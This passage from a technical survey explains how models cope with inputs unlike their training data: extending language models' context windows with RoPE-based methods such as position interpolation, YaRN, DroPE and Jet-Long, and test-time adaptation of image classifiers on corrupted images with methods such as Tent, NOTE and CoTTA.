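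Margins on two sides did more harm than margins on all sides to all four models, and much more to Pixtral. Margins on all sides add more tokens, so they should have done more harm if dilution were the main problem. Schild and de Melo conclude that the long, narrow shape matters more than the number of tokens, because it produces positions unlike those in training. This agrees with Bruce's finding that repeated tokens account for only a small part of the loss in DeiT-S. A developer who expects panoramas or long receipts should therefore include such shapes in the training images, as well as a range of sizes.

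## Language models reading texts longer than they were trained on

A text longer than those used in training gives a language model extra tokens at positions that did not occur in training, just as an enlarged image does for a vision transformer. The length of the longest training texts usually sets the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model accepts at once. For Meta's LLaMA models of 2023, it was 2,048 tokens, or a few pages of print. Attention works for any number of tokens, so a developer can remove the limit, but the model then stops making sensible predictions on texts longer than the window.

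Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, measured this failure by perplexity, which indicates how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gives the token that actually comes next at place $t$ a probability of $p_t$, then over $N$ tokens

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p_t\Big).$$

On a collection of books, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA had a perplexity of 7.2 with 2,048 tokens of context, roughly as if it were guessing among seven equally likely tokens. With 4,096 tokens, its perplexity exceeded 1,000, comparable to that of an untrained model.

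Chen and colleagues point out that a model given a question at position 3,000 cannot use an answer at position 2,900, although tokens 100 places apart were common in training. This failure is more severe than ignoring anything more than 2,048 tokens back.

### Angles that never occurred in training

LLaMA, like most open language models, marks positions with rotary position embedding (RoPE). RoPE splits each query and key vector into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a point in a plane. At position $m$, it rotates pair $j$ about the origin by an angle of $m\theta_j$:

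$$\begin{pmatrix} x'_{2j} \\ x'_{2j+1} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos m\theta_j & -\sin m\theta_j \\ \sin m\theta_j & \cos m\theta_j \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_{2j} \\ x_{2j+1} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \theta_j = 10000^{-2j/d},$$

where $d$ is the length of the vector and $j$ runs from 0 to $d/2-1$. Rotating a query and a key by the same angle doesn't change the match between them. The attention score therefore depends only on what the two vectors contain and on the distance $s$ between their positions:

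$$a(s) = \sum_{j=0}^{d/2-1} \big(A_j \cos s\theta_j + B_j \sin s\theta_j\big).$$

The coefficients $A_j$ and $B_j$ come from the query and key before rotation.

In LLaMA 7B, each vector has 64 pairs of coordinates. The fastest pair rotates by 57° per token and completes a turn about every six tokens, so it passes through every angle hundreds of times in a training text. The slowest needs about 54,000 tokens for a full turn. It covers only 14° over the training window of 2,048 tokens, but reaches 54° over 8,192 tokens. Of the 64 pairs, 23 do not complete a turn within the training window, so longer distances rotate them to angles that never occurred in training.

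A small calculation shows why new angles can be so harmful. Suppose the two slowest pairs contribute

$$108\cos(s\theta_{63}) - 108\cos(s\theta_{62})$$

to a score. Up to a distance of 2,048 the two terms nearly cancel, and the total never exceeds 1. At a distance of 8,192 it is 13.5. The softmax takes exponentials, so a score of 13.5 receives about 250,000 times as much weight as a score of 1. Training never penalized these coefficients, because they did no harm at any distance in the training texts.

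Chen and colleagues made the same point with all 64 pairs by fitting curves of this form to random values at distances from 0 to 2,048. The curves stayed roughly between −1 and 1 in that range, but beyond it they could exceed 8,000, and almost every trial had this problem. These are artificial curves, not scores from LLaMA, but they explain why the question at position 3,000 failed. The token there also attends to tokens more than 2,048 places back, and a single enormous score among them can take nearly all the weight from the answer at position 2,900.

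### Squeezing positions into the trained range

Chen and colleagues propose position interpolation, which scales all positions down to fit the old window. If $L$ is the old window length and $L'$ the new one, RoPE receives $mL/L'$ in place of position $m$. To extend the window from 2,048 tokens to 8,192, the program multiplies every position by 1/4, so position 3,000 becomes 750 and position 8,191 becomes 2,047.75. RoPE can compute rotations for fractional positions as easily as for whole ones, and all angles stay within the trained range.

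The method reduces positional resolution. Neighbouring tokens are now only a quarter of a step apart, so the fastest pair turns by 14° from one token to the next instead of 57°. Such small differences did not occur in training, so the weights need some further training. The table gives perplexities on books for LLaMA 7B.

| Version of LLaMA 7B | Further training steps | Perplexity at 2,048 tokens | Perplexity at 8,192 tokens |
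|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 7.20 | over 1,000 |
| Longer texts, positions unchanged | 10,000 | 7.21 | 7.69 |
| Interpolated positions | 0 | not reported | 16.10 |
| Interpolated positions | 200 | not reported | 7.12 |
| Interpolated positions | 1,000 | 7.13 | 6.95 |

Interpolation alone removes most of the increase in prediction error on longer texts, and 200 training steps remove the rest. After 1,000 steps, or about half a billion training tokens, the model predicts better with 8,192 tokens of input than the original did with 2,048, so it must be using some of the additional text.

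Training on longer texts without interpolation also lowered perplexity, but apparently because the model learned to ignore distant text instead of using it. Chen and colleagues hid a five-digit passkey in a long stretch of filler and asked the models to repeat it. After 10,000 training steps, the model trained without interpolation could find the passkey only within the last 2,560 tokens. Interpolated models could find it throughout windows of up to 32,768 tokens after 200 steps, though the criterion was lenient, requiring only a 20% success rate at each distance.

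Extended models do somewhat worse on short texts. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, LLaMA 7B scored 76.1% before the extension, 73.2% after an extension to 8,192 tokens and 64.7% after one to 32,768. Chen and colleagues suggest that BoolQ requires close attention to word order, which coarser positions would impair. But the model scored 75.5% when it was extended to 8,192 tokens with a different training dataset, so coarser positions cannot explain the whole drop.

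### Slowing only the slow rotations

Position interpolation slows all rotations equally, although the fast ones never leave the trained range. They complete many turns in training, so a longer text brings them no new angles, and they carry the information that separates a token from its neighbours. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, therefore treat each pair according to $r$, the number of turns it completes within the old window:

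- With more than 32 turns, the pair keeps its speed.
- With less than one turn, the pair slows by the full factor $s = L'/L$, as in position interpolation.
- In between, the new speed is a weighted average, $(1-\gamma)\,\theta_j/s + \gamma\,\theta_j$, with $\gamma = (r-1)/31$.

For LLaMA 7B, this leaves 17 pairs unchanged, slows 23 by the full amount and slows the other 24 partially. In a fourfold extension, a pair with 16.5 turns has $\gamma = 0.5$ and keeps 62.5% of its speed. Peng and colleagues chose the limits of 1 and 32 turns by experiment for the LLaMA family. YaRN also multiplies every attention score by a constant, about 1.63 for a sixteenfold extension. This counteracts the dilution that Bruce found in enlarged images.

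YaRN extended the context window of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 4,096 tokens to 65,536 with 400 training steps, and to 131,072 with another 200. The texts in those last 200 steps were only 65,536 tokens long, yet perplexity kept falling up to the new limit. Each step contained about four million tokens, so the training took more work than the number of steps suggests. Peng and colleagues report that extending the original LLaMA 7B to 32,768 tokens took 128 processor-hours with YaRN, while position interpolation took 640 to reach only 16,384.

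Among LLaMA 7B models extended sixteenfold, those that kept the fast rotations did better on short texts than the interpolated model. On MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, the original model scored 35.7%, the interpolated model 25.9%, the YaRN model 30.0%, and a version of YaRN without the multiplied scores 32.7%. These figures support Peng and colleagues' description of YaRN as having no downsides compared with position interpolation, but YaRN still lowered accuracy compared with the original models. The larger Llama 2 model fell from 55.8% to 51.9% on the same benchmark after its extension to 131,072 tokens.

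Developers often apply YaRN without further training, in which case low perplexity can be misleading. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) compares an untuned YaRN model with one that received only the last part of each text, cropped to the training length. Both kept their perplexity steady on texts up to twice that length, but neither could find information far from the question. Most words can be predicted from the few paragraphs before them, so a model can have low perplexity without using the earlier text.

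Gelberg and colleagues trace the failure to the slow pairs. Attention heads that attend to a fixed relative position, such as the previous token, rely mainly on the fast rotations, which YaRN leaves unchanged, while heads that match content, such as a question with its answer, rely mainly on the slow ones. Slowing these changes the match, more so at greater distances. They argue that no rescaling can avoid this, because if a pair completed less than one turn in training, slowing it by the full factor is the only way to keep its angles in the trained range.

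### Removing the encoding after training

If both the original and the rescaled rotations cause trouble at long distances, a developer can remove them, and the causal mask will still give the network some information about order. But models trained without a positional encoding from the start predict less well. Gelberg and colleagues attribute this to the beginning of training, when a network's token vectors are nearly identical. Attention over identical tokens is uniform, so without rotations the network has almost nothing from which to learn to prefer one position over another. RoPE's rotations make attention vary with position from the first training step.

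DroPE uses RoPE as a temporary training aid. The developer trains a model with RoPE, deletes the rotations from every layer, and then continues training on texts of the original length. In one experiment, a model with half a billion parameters trained on 14 billion tokens with RoPE and then on two billion more without it. It predicted texts of ordinary length as well as a model that kept RoPE for all 16 billion tokens.

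In another test, the models had to retrieve one of several labelled items hidden in texts twice as long as those in training. The DroPE model succeeded in 41.6% of trials, compared with 36.2% for a model that never had positional encodings, 19.4% for the best rescaled RoPE model and 0.5% for YaRN. On Llama 2 7B, DroPE raised the average score on three long-text tasks from 20.0 to 26.1, while untuned YaRN lowered it to 19.1.

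DroPE needs no long training texts, but it needs a lot of training. Recalibrating Llama 2 7B took 20 billion tokens, about twelve times as many as were used in the 400 steps of YaRN described above, although attention takes less computation per token on short texts. Gelberg and colleagues compared DroPE only with rescaling methods that had received no further training, so their results don't show that it beats a properly tuned YaRN model.

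### Exact positions nearby and shared positions far away

Jet-Long keeps the weights and needs no training at all. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jet-Long*, start from the observation that a model needs exact positions mainly for nearby tokens. If two tokens are at most 2,048 places apart, attention uses their true positions. For more distant tokens, it replaces each position $x$ by

$$f(x) = \Big\lfloor \frac{x}{G} \Big\rfloor, \qquad G = \max\Big(1, \Big\lceil \frac{L}{w} \Big\rceil\Big),$$

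where $L$ is now the current length of the text, $w$ is the window from training, and the brackets round down and up.

Suppose the window is 32,768 tokens and the text has 100,000. The ratio is 3.05, so $G = 4$. For tokens at positions 90,000 and 89,000, the model uses the true distance of 1,000. For tokens at 90,000 and 30,001, it uses the grouped positions 22,500 and 7,500, which are 15,000 apart. Tokens 30,000 to 30,003 all share the grouped position 7,500, so attention cannot use it to determine their order. All distances remain whole numbers within the trained range, whereas position interpolation produces fractions. If a text fits the old window, $G$ is 1 and the model works exactly as before.

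Jet-Long improved Qwen3-8B, which has a window of 32,768 tokens, on RULER, a benchmark of 13 artificial tasks such as finding items, following variables and counting words. Averaged over six lengths from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens, the unmodified model scored 73.1, YaRN 78.5 and Jet-Long 86.7. Self-Extend, an older method that also shares positions among distant tokens but uses a fixed group size, came closest at 84.7. Without exact positions for nearby tokens, Jet-Long's scores at the longer lengths fell below 5. The extra computation slowed the processing of a long prompt by 7–12%.

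On the instruction-following version of Qwen3-8B, another untuned method scored almost three points higher than Jet-Long at 65,536 tokens, but Jet-Long scored higher at 131,072.

### Which tasks carry over to greater lengths

The methods so far are meant to keep a model's attention working on longer texts, while theoretical work examines which tasks a model can extend to greater lengths at all. In *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, Han, Chai and Wang (2026) study the simplest case, one attention head that chooses a token by position alone. They fit the head to a task at a short length, apply the same formula to a longer sequence, and compute $\alpha$, the share of new positions at which attention still peaks on the right token.

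With RoPE, a head that learned to attend to the previous token still works in longer texts, because the right distance is 1 at every length. Its score peaks at a distance of 1, so it is right at every new position, and $\alpha = 1$. In copying, the right distance changes with length. When the second half of a sequence repeats the first, each token in the second half must attend to the token half a sequence earlier, which is 10 places back in a sequence of 20 tokens and 40 places back in a sequence of 80. A head that learned to look 10 places back is wrong throughout the longer sequence, so $\alpha = 0$.

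Han and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast. An attention head whose scores depend only on distance and have a single highest peak generalizes to longer texts exactly when the required distance is the same for nearly all new positions and the head can place its peak at that distance. Encodings that give each position its own vector show the opposite pattern. If all positions beyond the training length share one vector, a head can still find the first token of the text but cannot single out the previous token.

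The theorem requires the peak to be the highest value across all distances, including those absent from training. Chen and colleagues fitted curves that violate this condition, because they were small within the trained range and enormous outside it. Training may therefore fail to find a suitable head even if one exists. Han and colleagues report such a case for sine and cosine encodings. Some setting of the weights makes the head attend to the previous token at every length, but the weights they fitted at length 20 were right at only 34% of new positions at length 128.

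They also trained small transformers on sequences of up to 20 tokens and tested them on up to 80. In the simplest networks, six of the 35 combinations of task and encoding generalized. All six had $\alpha = 1$, and none of the other 29 exceeded 0.36. The separation is clean, but the tasks were chosen so that the content of the tokens gave no help. The theory does not cover addition or sorting, where the right token depends on what the tokens are, or finding a passkey, which an attention head can recognize by its content at any position.

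Han and colleagues review other theories, from 2025, of when models generalize to longer texts. Huang and colleagues link generalization to whether a task has a solution in C-RASP, a simple programming language that mimics what transformers can compute. They also predict that copying is hard. Izzo and colleagues derive how long the training sequences must be, and Golowich and colleagues relate success to sparse attention, in which each token draws on only a few others.

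### Writing the text into the weights

Full attention stores a key and a value for every earlier token, so each new token costs more as the text grows. Test-time training, an idea that researchers had applied to images before language, can store the text in the weights instead. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built a model called TTT-E2E whose attention covers only the last 8K tokens (K stands for 1,024). After every batch of $b$ = 1K tokens, the model takes one training step on the text it has just processed:

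$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{batch } i} \nabla \ell_t(W_{i-1}),$$

where $\ell_t = -\ln p_t$ is the loss on token $t$ and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Only dense layers in the last quarter of the network change. Each of these blocks also contains a second dense layer that stays frozen, to protect what the model learned before.

Ordinary training prepares weights to be used without such updates. In a small experiment, updating an ordinarily trained network helped only slightly. Tandon and colleagues therefore simulate the updates during the original training and choose starting weights that give a low loss once updated.

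At three billion parameters, TTT-E2E predicted the text of books slightly better than a model with full attention on inputs of up to 128K tokens, and it ran 2.7 times as fast at 128K. But it could not retrieve details. The table gives the share of passkeys each model found, next to the share of the text that fits in an 8K window.

| Length of text | Full attention | TTT-E2E | Share of text within the last 8K tokens |
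|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16K | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 32K | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 64K | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 128K | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The last two columns are almost the same, which is what we would expect if the model found the passkey only when it was within its attention window. The weight updates seem to preserve a text's subject and style, which help predict its next words, but not an arbitrary number like the passkey. Tandon and colleagues also trained a separate version for each length, so the experiment tests a way to process long texts with less computation, not whether a model can handle a length it wasn't trained on.

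*Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) tests its model, E2-TTT, on texts longer than those it was trained on. The model combines attention over 512 tokens with a small network that learns, during use, to produce each token's value from its key. Earlier designs of this kind saved computation by averaging some of the update settings over a chunk of several hundred tokens. E2-TTT still updates the small network's weights only once per chunk, but it computes how strongly each token should change them and how quickly that token's effect should fade.

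A version of E2-TTT with 1.3 billion parameters, trained from scratch on texts of about 2,000 tokens, found 93.6% of passkeys in texts of 16K tokens. An earlier design that averages these settings within chunks found 3.0%. Averaging the settings in E2-TTT cut its success rate at 8K tokens from 95.4% to 6.8%, so the improvement comes from the individual settings.

But a passkey is easy to find in repetitive filler. When the model had to find a number in more varied text, it succeeded 96.8% of the time at 2K tokens and 40.6% at 8K. Even within the training length, it did worse than full attention at extracting facts from real documents, scoring 43.6% against 53.3%.

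Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, keep full attention and use weight updates to improve it. Changing all the weights would require computing every key and value again, and for a text of 100,000 tokens, one such step takes as much computation as generating about 120,000 tokens. Their method instead computes the keys and values once and stores them. It then takes 32 training steps on random passages of 128 tokens, changing only the matrices that produce queries, so that the model learns to search the stored text better.

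The 32 steps took about as much computation as generating 8,192 tokens of reasoning before the answer, and the updates generally helped more. For Qwen3-4B, they raised average scores by 12.6 points on one collection of long-text tasks and by 14.1 on another. The gains were largest on tasks where the model had to find scattered evidence and small on summaries. Bansal and colleagues prove that an update improves attention to the relevant token if the loss directly rewards such attention. This is an idealized version, since the actual loss rewards predicting the next token. However, they also measured attention to the relevant tokens and found that the updates helped preserve it.

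### Accepted and usable length

Leading models now accept about a million tokens, enough for several long novels. Developers usually reach such lengths by training on short texts, then on longer ones in stages. But Bansal and colleagues observe that models accept far more text than they can reliably use. The models miss clauses in long contracts, functions deep in a code repository, and facts from earlier in a conversation.

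Some of these failures occur because the inputs are longer than those used in training. Tang and colleagues tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which has a 256K-token window, on the RULER benchmark with inputs up to four times that length.

| Method | 256K | 512K | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extension | 74.7 | 67.2 | 26.8 |
| YaRN | 62.2 | 59.8 | 57.7 |
| Jet-Long | 74.7 | 72.0 | 64.0 |

Without an extension, the model's score fell 48 points between 256K and a million tokens. Jet-Long changes only the positions and prevented 37 points of that loss, so most of the drop must come from positions outside the trained range. The remaining 11 points could come from the coarser positions or the longer text. YaRN did much better than no extension at a million tokens but lowered the score by 12 points at 256K, where no extension was needed. The unmodified model scored only about 75 at 256K,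 and unseen positions cannot explain that shortfall.

The difficulty of a task is easier to isolate when a model has been trained at every length tested. The full-attention model of Tandon and colleagues, which was trained this way, found a passkey almost every time at both 8K and 128K tokens. When the target was a long random identifier, it succeeded 64% of the time at both lengths, because reproducing such a string was hard for it regardless of length. When the target was a number hidden in more varied text, its success rate fell from 99% at 8K to 86% at 128K. The longer text caused errors on this task even though the model had been trained at that length.

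Bansal and colleagues saw larger losses on tasks closer to real work. They placed one error in a log of bank transactions and lengthened the log from 25 entries to 500. This took the text from hundreds of tokens to on the order of ten thousand, a length Qwen3 models can accept without any extension. Accuracy fell sharply as the log grew. Reasoning before answering helped with short logs but hardly at all with the longest. The error stayed the same, but a longer log has more entries to check, which makes the task harder, so extending the range of positions cannot fix this kind of failure.

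## Image classifiers on corrupted images, adapted from unlabelled test data

An image can have the expected size and still differ from the training images. Fog, a dirty lens or heavy compression changes the pixels but not the object, so the change is a covariate shift. A camera in fog also produces many images in a row with the same defect. Test-time adaptation uses this repetition to adjust a deployed classifier from only the unlabelled images it receives.

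### Fifteen types of corruption

Hendrycks and Dietterich created the standard test for this problem, ImageNet-C, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They applied 15 artificial corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs, in four groups: noise, blur, weather (such as snow and fog) and digital changes (such as pixelation and JPEG compression). Each corruption has five levels of severity, so there are 75 altered copies of every photograph. Researchers are not supposed to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark measures how a network handles damage absent from its training data.

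Some corruptions hide more of the object than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each network with AlexNet, an older one. If $E_{s,c}$ is a network's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},$$

and the average over the 15 types is the mean corruption error. For ResNet-50 it is 76.7%. On clean photographs ResNet-50 makes only 55% as many errors as AlexNet (23.9% against 43.5%), so much of its advantage disappears when the images are corrupted. Its accuracy falls from 76% on clean photographs to 39% on ImageNet-C.

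### The averages stored in batch normalization

Part of this loss comes from batch normalization, a layer that rescales each feature inside the network. For a feature value $x$ it computes

$$\text{BN}(x) = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the feature's mean and variance, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a learned scale and shift, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. During training, the layer calculates the mean and variance from the current batch of images. After training, it normally uses frozen averages from the training data, so that the prediction for one image doesn't depend on which other images arrive with it.

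Suppose a feature had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in training, and take $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. On a clear day, the layer turns a value of 3 into (3 − 2)/1 = 1. Fog halves all the feature's values, so the 3 becomes 1.5. With the frozen statistics, the layer outputs (1.5 − 2)/1 = −0.5. If the next step sets negative values to zero, as in ResNet-50, this output becomes 0. But fog has halved the mean and standard deviation too, to 1 and 0.5. With these new statistics, the layer outputs (1.5 − 1)/0.5 = 1, the same as on a clear day.

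### Re-estimating the averages

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, applied this correction to ImageNet-C. Their method changes no weights and needs no labels. It replaces the stored mean and variance in every batch normalization layer with values from the corrupted images. Because a few images give an unreliable estimate, they blend the new statistics with the old:

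$$\bar\mu = (1-w)\,\mu_s + w\,\mu_t, \qquad \bar\sigma^2 = (1-w)\,\sigma_s^2 + w\,\sigma_t^2, \qquad w = \frac{n}{N+n}.$$

Here $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s^2$ come from training, $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ come from $n$ test images, and the training statistics are weighted as if they came from $N$ images. With $N = 16$ and eight foggy images, the new statistics get a weight $w$ of one third. The mean in the example becomes 1.67 and the variance 0.75, so the value of 1.5 becomes −0.19. This moves the result only part of the way from −0.5 to 1, but the smaller correction also limits the harm if the eight images are unusual.

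ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 48.6% with eight images per estimate, and to 50.7% with all 50,000 images of a given corruption and severity. About 32 images were enough for most of the improvement. Schneider and colleagues conclude that the features the network relies on are still present in corrupted images, but that later layers had been receiving them on the wrong scale. New averages could not have restored features that the corruption had destroyed.

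The correction helps much less with other kinds of change, as the results for the same network show.

| Test images | Accuracy with frozen averages (%) | Accuracy with re-estimated averages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, one corruption at a time | 39.2 | 50.7 |
| ImageNet-C, all corruptions mixed | 38.9 | 39.1 |
| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 36.2 | 40.1 |
| ObjectNet, a separate collection of object photographs | 21.8 | 24.0 |

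The mixed stream has the same corruptions as the first row, but the network uses one average for fog, noise and blur, and that average fits none of them. The gain also disappeared for a network first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. Schneider and colleagues suggest that such varied training had already removed most of the difference in averages between clean and corrupted images.

### Training on each image's rotation

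Re-estimation can correct only a feature's mean and variance. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) also updates the network's weights. Since a test image has no label, the program creates one by rotating the image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network is trained to predict the angle.

The network has a set of shared early layers, with weights $\theta_e$, followed by two branches. One branch, $\theta_m$, names the object and the other, $\theta_s$, predicts the rotation. Training minimises the sum of both losses over the labelled training images:

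$$\min_{\theta_e,\theta_m,\theta_s}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell_m(x_i,y_i;\theta_m,\theta_e)+\ell_s(x_i;\theta_s,\theta_e)\Big].$$

When a test image $x$ arrives, the program minimises only the rotation loss $\ell_s(x;\theta_s,\theta_e)$ by adjusting the shared layers, then runs the object branch on the result. The standard version takes ten steps on randomly cropped and flipped copies of the image and discards the update after the prediction. The online version takes one step per image and keeps the changed weights for the next. (The language models that train on a long text as they read it apply the same idea to the next token.)

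A step that improves rotation prediction helps with objects only if the two tasks call for similar changes to the shared layers. For a small step of size $\eta$,

$$\ell_m(\theta-\eta\nabla\ell_s)\approx\ell_m(\theta)-\eta\,\langle\nabla\ell_m,\nabla\ell_s\rangle ,$$

where the gradient $\nabla\ell$ lists how fast a loss rises as each weight increases, and the brackets multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. If the object gradient is (3, 1) and the rotation gradient is (1, −1), the result is 3 − 1 = 2, so the step reduces the object loss even though it moves the second weight the wrong way. If the rotation gradient were (−1, 1), the result would be −2 and the step would do harm.

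Sun and colleagues prove that a small enough step helps whenever this product is positive and large enough and the loss is convex (roughly bowl-shaped). The losses of deep networks are not convex, but the researchers found the same pattern in experiments on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same 15 corruptions to small images in ten classes. Across its 75 combinations of corruption and severity, the correlation between the product and the improvement from the standard version was 0.93.

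On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, the online version more than tripled accuracy on many corruptions, and accuracy was still rising after 50,000 images. But the rotation task has to suit the images. In tests on video frames, accuracy on dogs rose from 14.7% to 22.4%, while accuracy on aeroplanes was no better than with joint training alone. Many aeroplane frames had black margins on two sides, which revealed the rotation, and an aeroplane against an empty sky may look plausible at any angle. The method also requires the developer to add the second branch before training, so it cannot adapt a classifier already trained without one.

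### Rewarding confident predictions

Tent, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced, works with an existing classifier and needs no second task. It adjusts the network to make its predictions more confident. The measure is entropy,

$$H(\hat y) = -\sum_{c} p(\hat y_c)\ln p(\hat y_c),$$

where $p(\hat y_c)$ is the probability the network gives to class $c$. With two classes, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give an entropy of 0.69, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. Wang and colleagues chose entropy because confident predictions are more often correct, and because entropy rises with the severity of the corruption.

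For each batch, Tent re-estimates the mean and variance, makes its predictions, and then takes one step on the scale and shift of every batch normalization layer:

$$\gamma \leftarrow \gamma - \eta\,\frac{\partial H}{\partial \gamma},\qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta - \eta\,\frac{\partial H}{\partial \beta}.$$

The new values take effect from the next batch. These parameters make up less than 1% of the network, and all other weights stay frozen. Updating so few parameters takes little computation and keeps the network close to what it learned in training. Sharing the parameters across a batch also prevents a trivial solution that is possible with a single image, which is to give all the probability to whichever class is already ahead.

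On ImageNet-C, Tent lowered ResNet-50's error rate to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for re-estimating the averages alone. Wang and colleagues also compared the three approaches on the most severe corruptions in CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, its counterpart with 100 classes.

| Method | Error on CIFAR-10-C (%) | Error on CIFAR-100-C (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 40.8 | 67.2 |
| Re-estimated averages | 17.3 | 42.6 |
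| Test-time training with rotation | 17.5 | 45.0 |
| Tent | 14.3 | 37.3 |

Re-estimating the averages accounts for most of the improvement, and Tent adds between three and five points. A network's confidence is a poor guide when most of its initial predictions are wrong. When Wang and colleagues took a network trained on handwritten digits and tested it on photographs of house numbers, its error rate was 71.3%, and Tent raised it to 79.8%.

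### Assuming that recent images are typical

Re-estimation, online test-time training and Tent assume that the images in the current batch, or in the recent past, are a fair sample of the images the network has to classify. This replaces the assumption that test images resemble the training images, but it is still a stationarity assumption, over a shorter period. The benchmark experiments satisfied it by presenting one corruption at a time, with the images in random order. Sun and colleagues also tested noise that grew gradually worse, and online test-time training still helped because each image resembled the one before.

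Small batches violate the assumption by chance. Suppose a feature's average differs from image to image with a standard deviation of 0.8. The mean of 64 randomly chosen images then typically misses the true mean by 0.8/√64 = 0.1, but the mean of four images misses it by 0.4. When Schneider and colleagues did not blend in the training statistics, re-estimation needed about eight images to do better than no adaptation. Sun and colleagues avoided the problem in the standard version of their method, which adapts to one image at a time, by using group normalization, which computes statistics within each image.

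Streams sorted by class violate it systematically. Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022) give the example in *NOTE* of a self-driving car, whose camera records mostly other cars on a motorway and many more pedestrians and bicycles in town. Suppose the earlier feature, with a training mean of 2, has an average value of 3 for cars. On a clear day, frozen statistics turn a typical car's value of 3 into 1. If every image in the batch shows a car, the re-estimated mean is 3 and the same value becomes 0. The layer has then removed the signal that distinguishes a car from a pedestrian, even though the images were not corrupted.

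Sorted streams also distort Tent's updates. If all the images in a batch show cars, Tent can lower the entropy of its predictions for the whole batch by raising the scale and shift of features that indicate "car". The change persists when the next batch shows pedestrians.

In the extreme case, the network assigns every image to the same class. This minimises Tent's objective, because predictions that give one class a probability of 1 have zero entropy. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced such a collapse in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* by running Tent with a very high learning rate on mildly noisy images. Within a few steps, the model gave every image the same label.

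On long streams, smaller errors can build up to a similar result. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows this with CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the possible classes. The researchers used a method that adjusts part of the text for each image and normally resets it afterwards. Without resets, accuracy fell below 10% within about 2,000 images and ended at around 3%. The researchers explain that early mistakes alter the parameters and later updates reinforce those mistakes.

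### Three ways to stabilise adaptation

NOTE, the method of Gong and colleagues, addresses sorted streams with two changes. The first is a normalization layer that starts from the stored averages and corrects them separately for each image, but only if the image differs from them by more than chance would explain. If a feature has $L$ positions in the image and a stored standard deviation of $\sigma$, its mean over those positions should vary by about $s = \sigma/\sqrt{L}$. The layer keeps the stored mean if the difference is at most $4s$, and otherwise shifts it by the excess. With a stored mean of 2, a standard deviation of 1 and 64 positions, $4s$ is 0.5. An image with a mean of 2.3 therefore keeps the stored mean, while a foggy image with a mean of 1 gets a corrected mean of 1.5. The layer corrects the variance in a similar way. Other images in the batch can't affect either correction.

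The second change is a memory of 64 images from which the method learns. The images have no labels, so the method uses the network's predictions as their classes. When the memory is full, a new image from a class that is not among the most common in the memory replaces a random image from one of the most common classes. A new image from one of the most common classes can replace only an image of its own class, with a probability that keeps old and new images equally represented. Every 64 images, the method updates the stored averages and takes one entropy step on this balanced sample.

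On CIFAR-10-C streams with images grouped by class, NOTE had an error rate of 21.1%, about 15 points below the best earlier method. With images in random order, its error rate was 17.6%, about the same as the best competitor's 17.8%. However, Gong and colleagues put the new normalization layer into the network before training, so a developer cannot simply add it to a classifier that has already been trained.

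SAR modifies Tent by updating the network only on images with low entropy and steering it towards a flat region of the entropy loss, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023). There, a small change to the parameters hardly changes the loss, so one misleading batch should do less damage. The SAR paper also introduced tougher tests that later researchers have adopted, with single-image batches, mixed corruptions and changing class frequencies.

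CoTTA is designed for long streams in which conditions keep changing. Gong and colleagues describe two safeguards. CoTTA learns from predictions averaged over altered copies of an image and over successive versions of the weights, because these averages are less erratic than a single prediction. It also resets randomly chosen weights to their original values from time to time. If each step reset 1% of the weights, about 63% would have been reset at least once after 100 steps. Resetting gives errors less time to accumulate, but it also erases useful adjustments at the same rate.

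None of these safeguards guarantees that low entropy means high accuracy. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran DeYO, a more recent entropy-based method, five times on the same blurred images, changing only the random seed. The final entropies were all between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%, and the run with the lowest entropy had the second-lowest accuracy. Shamsi and colleagues therefore adapt several copies of the normalization parameters at once, push them to differ and combine their predictions. This improved accuracy by about one to four percentage points on the tests introduced with SAR.

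### How quickly a model can recover

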